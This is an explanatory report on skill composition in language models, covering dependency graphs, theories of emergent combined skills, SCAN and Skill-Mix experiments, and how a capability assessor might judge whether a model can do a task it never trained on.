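# Skill composition as a route by which AI models reach tasks they were never trained on

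## Skills, their combinations and the judgement to be made

Skill composition is the use of several separately learned abilities on one task that needs them all. It bears on a practical question about language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents: can a model do a task it was never trained on? A company asks this about work it hopes to automate. A safety assessor asks it about tasks that could do serious harm, and wants an answer before anyone tries them. A task's absence from the training data doesn't show that the model will fail at it, because the model may have been trained on all the parts of the task separately.

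Training takes several forms. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. In *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), the developer collects many of the model's own answers, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses no example answers. The model produces answers, a checker scores them (in the simplest version, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

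"Managing" a task also needs a measure, usually *pass@n*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts. (Papers mostly write pass@k, but this report uses n because k is also the usual letter for the number of skills a task requires at once.) A model that succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.1, independently, has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. That higher figure is relevant only to someone who can easily recognise a correct answer among the attempts; for anyone else, the relevant figure is pass@1.

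### Four explanations of a success

A *skill* is an ability that can be tested on its own and is used in many tasks, such as using a metaphor, inserting an item in a list or applying a theorem. The skills that a larger task requires are its *component skills* (some papers write "atomic skills"). A *combined task* requires several skills, used together or in sequence. A *novel combination* is a set of skills that the model learned separately but that never appeared together in training.

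A model that performs a task it was supposedly never trained on may have seen that task in its training data after all. In *Skill-Mix*, which introduces a test of combining randomly chosen skills, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) point out that evaluations drawn from exams and textbooks are open to this problem, and that close variants of a test question in the training data distort results as much as the question itself. Outsiders can rarely check, since developers seldom release their training text.

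Alternatively, X is a novel combination of familiar parts that the model put together. Or the model lacked a part and worked it out on the spot, which is closer to discovery. Evidence about combining skills is a poor guide to that case. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which practice at combined tasks helped only modestly once a task required a new skill. Finally, somebody may have supplied the part at run time, in the prompt, in a document the model could look up, or as a ready-made plan. The ability then belongs jointly to the model and its helper, and it may vanish without the help.

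An experimenter can rule out some of these routes by design. For *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 small string operations with meaningless names. For example, func_16 drops a letter that repeats its neighbour, and func_15 puts each letter in angle quotes. The model first learned each operation separately. After that, its prompts gave the names without the definitions. To work out func_15(func_16("aab")), it has to apply func_16 from memory to get "ab", then func_15 to get "«a»«b»". The invented names guard against earlier exposure, and withholding the definitions guards against help at run time. Real tasks lack these controls, so an assessor usually has to argue about which explanation is more likely.

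### Drawing a task as a graph

To ask whether a model has the parts of X, one first needs to list the parts and how they connect. He et al. do this with a *dependency graph*, in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow carries a result from one use to the next. The graph has no loops, and the output of the last node is the answer.

Their running example is the construction of a binary search tree from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Such a tree stores numbers so that everything in the branch to the left of a number is smaller than it and everything in the branch to the right is larger. Only one skill is involved, insertion:

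- Insert 1 into the empty tree. It becomes the top.
- Insert 2 into the tree that results. It is larger than 1, so it goes to the right of 1.
- Insert 3 into that tree. It is larger than 1 and larger than 2, so it goes to the right of 2.

The dependency graph is therefore insert 1 → insert 2 → insert 3. (It happens to look like the finished tree, which is also a single line, but the tree is the answer and the graph is the route to it.)

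A node v applies a skill f_v to an input x_v and gives the output z_v = f_v(x_v). The input is x_v = ψ_v(ℓ_v, z_u, …), where ℓ_v is what the task specifies at that node (here, which number to insert), the z_u are the outputs of all nodes with an arrow into v, and ψ_v is the rule that assembles them. A model can have the skill f_v and still fail at assembling the input. For example, it may insert a number correctly when a tester supplies a well-formed tree, but fail in the full task because it garbled the tree while carrying it forward from earlier steps.

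He and colleagues sort these graphs into three shapes of increasing difficulty and use the shapes to compare kinds of RL training. The tree above is a *single-skill chain*. Only its length makes it hard, because one early mistake corrupts every later step.

In a *multi-skill chain*, the steps use different skills. For example, a model might be given the list [1, 2, 3], with positions counted from zero, and asked to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Besides keeping track of which step it is on, the model has to switch between operations and give each one input in the form it requires.

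*Branch-merge graphs* split the work and join it again. One example is a segment tree, which repeatedly halves a list of numbers and stores a summary of every piece, including the largest sum of any unbroken run in it. Four skills are enough: halving a stretch, summarising a single number, merging two summaries, and packaging the result. In the list −3, 2, 4, −1, the largest sum is 2 in the left half and 4 in the right, but the largest overall is 2 + 4 = 6, from a run that crosses the midpoint. The merging step can find this run only because each summary also records the largest sums of runs that touch each end of its half. In a chain, each step needs only the latest result, whereas here the solver can do either half first and must then retrieve a result from further back and match it with the right partner.

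### How finely to cut

Researchers choose how much of a task each node covers, because nothing in the task determines this. They could treat "build a search tree" as a single node, or divide even the insertion step into comparing two numbers, stepping left or right and attaching the new item. Sometimes they choose for convenience. Yu and colleagues, for example, removed skills from their list that were awkward to combine with others or too specialised to fit many topics.

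To be useful for judging an unfamiliar task, each node should be a skill that a tester can examine alone and that training plausibly covered. If the division is too coarse, one node is the task itself under another name, and whether the model can do it remains unanswered. If the division is too fine, the model passes every node because each is trivial, and all the difficulty is in the arrows, which nobody tested.

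A poor division of a task into skills tends to show in the pattern of errors. If failures rise gradually with the number of steps, the diagram may have the right skills, with errors accumulating over the steps. If failures cluster on one pair of skills, even though the model uses each correctly elsewhere, combining them is probably a separate skill that the diagram is missing.

### Why most combinations are missing from training

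Training data can't cover nearly all combinations of skills, so novel combinations are more than a curiosity. The number of ways to choose k skills from N is N!/(k!(N − k)!). For 1,000 skills, Yu and colleagues note, this exceeds 10^10 for sets of four and 10^12 for sets of five; the figures are about 41 billion and 8.3 trillion. They put RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, at no more than 50 billion sentences. If each sentence showed exactly four skills, covering every set of four would require more than four in five sentences to show a set that no earlier sentence had shown. Sets of five outnumber the sentences by over a hundred to one.

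Counting sets of skills doesn't account for how rare the skills are, so Yu and colleagues add an estimate. Let p be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, q the share on a given topic and L the number of sentences. A particular set of k skills on a particular topic should appear about p^k · q · L times. With their upper limits for the less common skills on their list (p = 0.0144, q = 0.0022), the formula gives at most 0.07 appearances for five skills and 0.001 for six. For four skills it gives nearly 5, so the estimate cannot rule out that a model saw the combination in training.

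The formula treats skills as statistically independent, an assumption that could be verified only for pairs. It also concerns sets of skills picked at random, whereas people write about sets that serve some purpose. The argument establishes that most combinations are absent from any corpus, so a model that handles a large random sample of them must be doing more than recalling. But it can't establish that the combination behind a specific task is absent, because that requires searching the corpus.

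### Older forms of the question

Psychologists had a theory of how skills combine well before language models existed. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) describes learners as starting with facts about a skill, which they apply through slow, general-purpose reasoning. Practice turns these facts into procedures, and a process Anderson calls composition merges steps that regularly follow each other into one. For example, someone who keeps dialling Mary's number starts with a separate rule for each digit and ends with a single rule that dials 432-2815. One geometry student first matched a theorem to a problem piece by piece, with long pauses and rereadings, but a few problems later saw at once that the theorem applied.

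Yuan and colleagues cite this theory as the human counterpart of what they study in models, but the parallel is looser than the shared word "composition" suggests. Anderson's composition merges steps that have already run in sequence, so it explains how a combination becomes fluent. The merged rule is also less general, since it can dial only Mary's number, while the original rules could dial any number. The learner's first, halting attempt is a better analogue of a novel combination, and in Anderson's theory that attempt relies on general reasoning over stored facts.

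In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosophers Fodor and Pylyshyn used language to argue that human thought is *systematic*, meaning that some abilities come tied to others. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised sentences from a giant phrase book could well know one and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that minds work on structured representations with reusable parts, and that neural networks, which had no such parts built in, could at best be the hardware that implements them.

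Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about a system's internal representations, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses, and a system may behave systematically without having systematic representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language of only four sentences, every pairing of two names with one verb. A system that simply listed the four would behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why the set is complete. The distinction matters even to an assessor, who cares about behaviour first, because a perfect score from a list is no reason to expect success on a fifth sentence.

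*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned the behavioural half of the dispute into an experiment by introducing SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial English, each paired with its sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on part of SCAN and tested them on the rest. The best networks' results are below.

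| What the test commands demanded | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commands held out at random | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in larger commands, after training on it only alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in larger commands, after training on it only alone | 1.2% |

The gap between the last two rows arises because the left-turn action appears throughout the training answers, including those for "walk left", while JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump" on its own. The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Accuracy rose to 38.3% when training included 8 composed "jump" commands, and to 88.4% when it included 32. So the networks could generalise, but they needed a range of examples to do it and could not work from the rule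 alone.

The SCAN results also show how much depends on the way commands are divided into skills. In one typical run on "turn left", all 45 errors were commands joining something to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice", though the network handled both phrases alone. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong. A human reader would naturally treat each word as a skill, but the network evidently didn't. The length test has a similar flaw. Lake and Baroni observed that every element of the longer commands had appeared in training. But "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions and training stopped at 22, so, as *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) explains, the networks never met the pattern "around left/right thrice", which about 80% of the test commands contain. The test measures recombination if the skills are words, but if they are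 patterns like this one, it mostly measures how networks handle a skill missing from their training.

By 2022 a large language model could nearly solve the length test. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) lists 99.7% for least-to-most prompting, against 8.2% for a fine-tuned GPT-3. The method's own paper, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), shows that the plan came from the prompt, which contained 8 worked examples of splitting a command into short ones and 14 of translating the short ones, chosen to cover the whole meaning of the language. The result is a success for the model and prompt together, but weak evidence about what the model would do unaided.

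Training a model specifically to combine skills also works. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer, the network design behind current language models, on a stream of small puzzles. Each puzzle had new word meanings for the model to infer and combine. The model's error fell below 1% on SCAN's tests of new word combinations, including the "jump" test. On a comparable puzzle with invented words, people gave the strictly rule-following answer 80.7% of the time, so a system need not be perfect to count as human-like. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the wider literature. New architectures alone did not produce systematic behaviour, even with perfectly systematic data, but training aimed at composition helped.

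Researchers disagree about how far such training generalizes. Lake and Baroni report that their most systematic network also inferred rules absent from its training. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model does poorly on rules even slightly outside the training range and behaves unsystematically on many problems within it. These are small networks trained on toy languages, so their scores are weak evidence about a large model of 2026. But anyone assessing a large model faces the same question of how far practice at combining skills generalizes.

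### The order of the assessment

To judge whether a model can do a task X, an assessor first considers the theoretical reasons to expect it to combine skills. Theorists study this with a *skill graph*, a diagram that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. The assessor then tests whether this model does combine skills, and predicts its success at X from its scores on the parts of X, since trying X itself may be impossible or unwise. The assessor next checks what further training added, and then examines the *harness*, because it may combine skills when the model cannot. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up work and decides what information each call to the model includes.

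The next question is whether X breaks down entirely into skills that harmless work also uses, or needs *hazard-specific knowledge*, which harmless work seldom calls for. Restriction comes last because it depends on the answer. *Data filtering*, which removes chosen material before training, can take out specialised knowledge, but it has nothing to remove when the only danger is a combination of skills that never appeared in the data.

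## The theory that larger models become competent at combined skills

Language models get better at predicting the next word as they grow larger and train on more text. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that this improvement comes with competence at combined skills, including combinations that never appeared in training. Their argument is the main theoretical reason to expect a model to manage a novel combination, and much of the later theory extends it or offers an alternative. They take a measured regularity in prediction error as given and work out, mostly by counting, what it implies about skills. They don't try to explain what happens inside a network during training.

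### The part of the error that scale removes

A model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a fragment of one). Its *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. This loss falls smoothly as developers add training text and *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Formulas that describe the fall go by the name of *scaling laws*. Arora and Goyal use the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their Chinchilla models in 2022:

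L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is irreducible because a human writer could have continued most sentences in several ways, so even a perfect model would often fail to predict the next word. The other two terms are the *excess loss*, which comes from the model's shortcomings.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. With ten times as many of both, the loss is 1.73. The total has fallen by only 7%, but the excess has halved, and Arora and Goyal think this explains why tiny drops in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. (Ten times the parameters and ten times the data cost about a hundred times the computation, since the cost of training grows with their product.)

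The theory connects excess loss with understanding using a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to be either group, but any adult reader knows that it means the councilmen. A tester can check whether a model understands this with a *cloze question*, here a multiple-choice question added to the text: who feared violence? A model that gives the two options equal probability has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is excess because a human has no uncertainty about the answer. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them will predict badly at many points in ordinary text. Lowering the excess loss should therefore reduce such errors.

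Arora and Goyal then assume that every text has suitable cloze questions on which a model's average loss stays within a small factor (1.1, say) of its excess loss on ordinary prediction. They can prove something like this only for rather artificial questions, such as "is the next word in list A or in list B?" Everything below depends on the assumption that a model's loss on natural questions about meaning also tracks its excess loss this closely. They also concede that some skills are hard to test this way, because a multiple-choice question about irony, for example, tends to reveal the irony.

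Some independent evidence supports treating loss as a stand-in for ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of various sizes on various amounts of the same body of text. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

### Texts as random bundles of skills

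The skill graph has skills on one side and pieces of text on the other, each text a paragraph to a few pages long. A line joins a text to a skill if answering the text's cloze questions requires that skill. In the simplest version, every text requires exactly k randomly chosen skills.

The Winograd sentence shows the reason for the randomness. Besides resolving a pronoun, the reader has to understand "because" and know something about councilmen, permits and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would require quite a different mix of skills. Arora and Goyal need to assume that there are far more possible texts than skills, but they don't need to list the skills.

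A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the cloze questions of texts that need that skill. Its competence on a *set* of skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them. A text that needs five skills therefore counts towards five single skills and ten pairs. If the model gets it wrong, the error counts against all of these, even when only one skill was at fault. This measure is harsh, but it lets Arora and Goyal avoid defining what it means to combine skills, because a model counts as having combined them if it correctly answers the questions on a text that needs them all.

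### How errors spread over skills

Suppose a model makes errors on a share θ of texts. Arora and Goyal count a text as an error if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2, so an average loss of δ per text means θ is at most 2δ. The question is then which skills these errors affect.

Counting gives a partial answer. Every text has the same number of links, so the average error rate over all skills is also θ. If θ is 0.1, at most a fifth of the skills can have error rates above 50%, because otherwise the average would exceed 0.1. But errors might still be concentrated in a fifth of the skills. They may not be random, because the model learned from text of the same kind and its mistakes could depend on the skills in any way. Arora and Goyal therefore allow any pattern of errors, as though an adversary who knew the whole graph had chosen which texts the model would get wrong.

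Their Theorem 8 limits the damage this adversary can do. Let α be the share of skills for which one gives up any guarantee, and let β be a number above 1, with βα below 1. Then at least 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

k · θ · KL(βα‖α) > H(θ)

where, with logarithms to base 2,

- H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)
- KL(q‖α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α))

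The paper states the condition at greater length, but it reduces to this. H(θ) measures the adversary's freedom to choose which texts contain errors. Among n texts, there are about 2^(n·H(θ)) ways to choose a share θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how unlikely a given choice is to concentrate its harm on one group of skills. The chosen texts have kθn links to skills in total. If the group makes up a share α of all skills, each link lands in it with probability α, and the chance that a larger share q of the links lands there is about 2^(−kθn·KL(q‖α)).

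Multiplying the number of choices by this chance gives the expected number of choices that overload the group, roughly 2 to the power n·(H(θ) − kθ·KL(βα‖α)). If the condition holds, the exponent is negative, and because n is enormous, the expected number is practically zero. A random graph therefore almost certainly contains no such choice for the adversary to make. There are also many possible groups of skills, but too few compared with the choices of texts to affect the result. Each text the adversary spoils affects k random skills, so the harm spreads across the skills.

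Take θ = 0.1 and α = 0.2. Then H(θ) is 0.469. With k = 8, KL(βα‖α) has to exceed 0.469/0.8 = 0.586, which happens once βα reaches about 0.613. So β is about 3.07, and at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of at most about 31%. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

| Skills per text (k) | Error rate that at least 80% of skills stay within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% (from plain counting; the theorem adds nothing) |
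| 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 24% |

These are weak guarantees for a model that gets nine texts in ten right, though the true rates may be much better. The table also shows that errors are harder to concentrate on particular skills when each text mixes more of them. Arora and Goyal therefore expect complex text to teach more than simple text at the same loss, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

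### From single skills to sets of eight

To get from single skills to pairs, Arora and Goyal regroup the texts. Join them at random in twos and keep all the questions. Each joined piece uses 2k skills, which one can regard as k pairs. (When k is even, each pair can come from within one of the original texts, so the pairs are skills that the model really had to use together.)

Joining texts also doubles the chance that a piece contains an error. But if the model's loss has halved, so that errors affect a fraction θ/2 of the original texts, at most a fraction θ of the joined pieces contain one. The graph linking joined pieces to pairs of skills has the same k and θ as the earlier graph linking texts to single skills, so Theorem 8 gives pairs the same guarantee that single skills had before the loss halved.

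Corollary 13 is the general version. When the loss is divided by j, the guarantee that held for single skills now holds for sets of j skills. Under the scaling law, halving the excess loss takes roughly a tenfold increase in parameters and data. In the example with k = 8, at least 80% of single skills had error rates of at most 31%. After one tenfold increase, the same is true of at least 80% of pairs of skills, after two it is true of sets of four, and after three it is true of sets of eight.

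Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10^4 skills and a model that is already good at single skills after training on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models of the GPT-2 generation. Scaling up tenfold three times gives 10^13 tokens and proficiency in most sets of eight skills. There are (10^4)^8 = 10^32 such sets if different orders are counted separately. Even if every token in the corpus completed a new set, training would have covered only one set in 10^19. (The paper's comparison has 10^10 × 10^8 where one would expect 10^13, but both figures are far below 10^32.) A model with this proficiency must therefore handle sets of skills that never appeared together in its training data.

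### A combination that someone chose on purpose

Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption about text, without the theorem. If each ordinary text mixes eight of 10^4 skills at random, practically every new text combines eight skills that never appeared together in training. A model that understands 90% of new texts is therefore handling novel combinations almost all the time. The theorem adds a limit on how unevenly the remaining errors can fall.

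The theory's weakest point is its assumption that skills are mixed at random. If skills usually appear together in the same groups, a corpus contains far fewer novel combinations than random mixing would produce, and a model could reach a low loss by handling those groups well. Skill-Mix, the test inspired by this theory, avoids the problem by drawing skills at random.

The guarantee is also an average over the training distribution. The more general version of the theorem weights skills by their frequency, so a set of rare skills has almost no weight. Somebody assessing a dangerous task usually has one set in mind, perhaps drawn from two specialist fields that nobody writes about together. The guarantee can hold even if that set falls within the exempted 20%. Arora and Goyal allow for text that comes in clusters, such as news, mathematics or science, but they can't predict how fast the loss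 falls within each cluster. A model can therefore have a good overall loss and a poor one in a small field.

The guarantee covers only multiple-choice questions about text drawn from the training distribution. A request to carry out an unusual plan isn't drawn from that distribution, and producing a plan is harder than answering questions about one. Arora and Goyal leave extending the guarantee to text generation for future work.

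The results are lower bounds, so they aren't evidence that a model will fail at a rare combination, and Arora and Goyal expect that real models may do better. The theory gives an assessor one more reason not to rely on a combination's absence from the training data, but it doesn't give the probability that a model will succeed at a particular combination. Because it assumes the scaling law and offers no mechanism, it also can't show which combinations will be hard for a network.

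### Skills joined through a network of links

Two later papers replace the scaling law in Arora and Goyal's theory with a simple model of learning. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) describe a learner that can pick up a new skill only from a text whose other skills it already knows. It starts with texts that need a single skill. Each skill it learns can leave other texts with only one unknown skill, so learning can become a chain reaction. Whether it does depends on the ratio of training texts to skills. The threshold is about 1 when texts need three skills on average and about 2.5 when they need five.

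In Liao and colleagues' model, texts that mix more skills are harder to learn from, whereas such texts strengthen Arora and Goyal's guarantee. The two results are compatible because Arora and Goyal compare texts at the same loss, while Liao and colleagues ask how much text is needed to lower the loss.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, use the same chain reaction for learning basic concepts, then add levels of skills built on those concepts, with advanced skills requiring simpler ones. They link two skills at the same level if the pair occurred together often enough in training and the model has the prerequisites of both. They then make a strong assumption, which they call transitivity, that a model that has learned to combine A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. Applied repeatedly, this implies that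 the model can combine any two skills connected by a path of links, however long.

This turns the question into a classic one about random graphs. While skills have fewer than one link each on average, the graph consists of small fragments. Above one link, a single *giant component* forms and soon contains most of the skills. If d is the average number of links, the share γ of skills in the giant component is the solution of γ = 1 − exp(−dγ). A task that needs m skills works if all m are in the component, so the model succeeds with probability at least γ^m. For m = 5:

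| Average links per skill (d) | Share of skills in the giant component (γ) | Guaranteed success with five skills (γ^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

In this formula, γ is the chance that a skill has any connection to the main body of skills. It isn't a success rate, although the formula resembles the common method of predicting performance on a combined task by multiplying separate success rates. A model could be excellent at a skill in isolation and still be unable to combine it with anything.

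This account is more informative than Arora and Goyal's about rare combinations. It implies that a model can combine two skills that never appeared together in training, as long as each appeared with enough others, and that failure is most likely for isolated skills. The "jump" command in Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiments, which appeared in training only on its own, fits this picture. But transitivity is an assumption, and surely too generous for long paths. In the model, combining two skills connected by a path of twenty links is no harder than combining two that training paired directly.

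Nayak and Varshney's theory also predicts plateaus as models grow. If a task draws on skills from several separate levels of difficulty, performance rises as the skills at one level become connected, stalls, and rises again when the next level connects. Under this theory, a plateau in a model family's scores therefore does not show that larger models will stop improving. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the framework to models that reason before answering, and treats that reasoning as a random search along the paths of a learned skill graph. In this analysis, longer reasoning can enable a model to do tasks on which making it larger had stopped helping.

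### Whether the ability arrives suddenly

Arora and Goyal describe gradual improvement and say "slow emergence" would be the more accurate term, whereas Nayak and Varshney predict a true jump at a critical size. The difference matters for safety because people would have no time to prepare for a dangerous ability that appeared without warning.

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and early reports described such abilities as appearing abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the abruptness usually comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and three models of increasing size get each token right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if only perfect answers count,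 the success rates are 3%, 17% and 59%, and on a small test set the 3% may well look like zero.

They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, in which earlier papers had reported emergent arithmetic. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact scoring, performance stayed low in the smaller models and rose late, as the earlier papers had found. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two measures. One was exact match, and the other was a multiple-choice score that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise.

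Several replies accept that scoring can create jumps and deny that it creates all of them. Du and colleagues found that on four of their benchmarks (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. For the exam questions, the turn was still there when they measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct ones. (Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier, but they argue that such improvement doesn't always mean better performance on the task.)

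*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the statistic's threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more basic counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

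*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) disagrees with both camps. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, but this one trained hundreds of small transformers on addition, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. The seed sets the starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any in training and those that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful group rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could easily see a sudden jump. The split also appeared in the models' loss, so strict scoring didn't produce it.

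They found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layer in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on text that was 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero, while a model three times the size learned it consistently. If this holds for other abilities, one model's failure at a combined task is weak evidence that models of its size can't do it.

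Nayak and Varshney accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scores but maintain that an underlying ability to combine skills has a threshold. No experiment has measured that ability directly, so their position remains a conjecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, reasonably suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, test subset and prompt, and if someone can identify a mechanism. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), nobody had yet conclusively verified even the basic assumptions, such as that the abilities are really new and don't depend on memorised text.

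A jump caused by the scoring method can still matter for combined tasks. If an answer is useful only when every step is right, a rise from 3% to 59% in fully correct answers changes what people can do with the model. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues implies that finer measures, such as the number of steps completed correctly, can reveal the improvement in advance.

### When having the parts is not enough

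Recent work has begun to show how models combine skills. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers to look up the value of a variable and to do addition in which the total wraps around, as on a clock. The models could then handle pairings of variables and numbers that were absent from training. The researchers found that the same component did the addition whether the numbers appeared directly or had to be looked up first. Such reuse would explain why models need little extra training to combine skills, at least in a setting this simple.

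Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* that, under favourable conditions, composition can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. They consider a machine that updates its state by a fixed rule at each of T steps, like a running total, and a learner that must predict the final state. Direct training on every intermediate state needs a number of labels that grows at least in proportion to T, while the number needed to master short stretches and compose them grows more slowly than any power of T. In a version that resembles reinforcement learning, the starting model only has to solve short stretches with reasonable probability, which can be an exponentially weaker requirement than solving the whole. These proofs assume that the same rule applies at each step and that the current state contains everything the next step needs, which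 is true of few real tasks.

Large models tend to learn simple skills before the tasks that combine them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as changing "run" to "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. These exceptions suggest that a researcher's list of components may not match the skills a model actually uses. The models scored at or near zero throughout pretraining on several combined tasks that involved reversing a word.

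Learning component skills first is not necessarily enough for a model to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that models must encounter those skills in combinations before they can recombine them in deeper, unseen ones. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) shows mathematically how such a failure can arise, using simple linear networks that learn relations between invented entities and represent each relation as a fixed step in space. In one experiment, relation z was always equivalent to x followed by y, but the training facts about z concerned different entities from the facts that chained x and y. A network could fit all of these facts perfectly and still represent the relationship between x, y and z incorrectly, and further training on the same facts could not correct the error.

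Rydel then added one fact that connected the two ends of a single x-then-y path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with one, two and three layers got 77%, 100% and 100% of the withheld combinations right. Without the extra fact, they got 11%, 3% and 3% right.

These are toy networks, and the result doesn't contradict Arora and Goyal, whose random mixing of skills would almost certainly supply such a link. The result applies to data that systematically lacks the link, which may well be the case for a dangerous combination that nobody writes about. In that case, a low overall loss is weak evidence of whether the model can make the connection, or of how little extra information it would need to do so.

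## Testing whether a model can combine skills

Theory gives reasons to expect that large models can combine skills, but finding out how well a particular model does so requires a test. One way is to choose skills at random and ask the model to use them all at once. Yu and colleagues took this approach in Skill-Mix in 2023, and several later tests borrow from it.

### Running the test

The tester needs a list of skills and a list of topics. Yu and colleagues used 101 skills from fields such as logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it appears in any large model's training data. They left out skills that turn up in almost any text, since a model could show them by accident, and skills that even a human would struggle to recognize in a text. The 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire,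 are uncommon but not obscure.

For a chosen k, the tester then does the following:

1. Draw k skills and one topic at random.
2. Give the model the name, definition and an example of each skill, and ask for a short text on the topic that illustrates all of them.
3. Ask the model to improve its answer and keep it to k − 1 sentences.
4. Have a grader, usually another language model, mark the result out of k + 3. Each skill earns a point, and there is one point each for staying on topic, making sense and respecting the limit.

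With fewer sentences than skills, the model can't just give every skill a sentence of its own.

The tester collects three answers for each draw, has each one graded three times and takes the majority verdict on every point. A draw counts as a success if any of the three answers earns full marks, so the headline score is a pass@3. A score of 36% could mean a pass@1 anywhere from 12%, if only one answer earned full marks in each successful draw, to 36%, if all three did.

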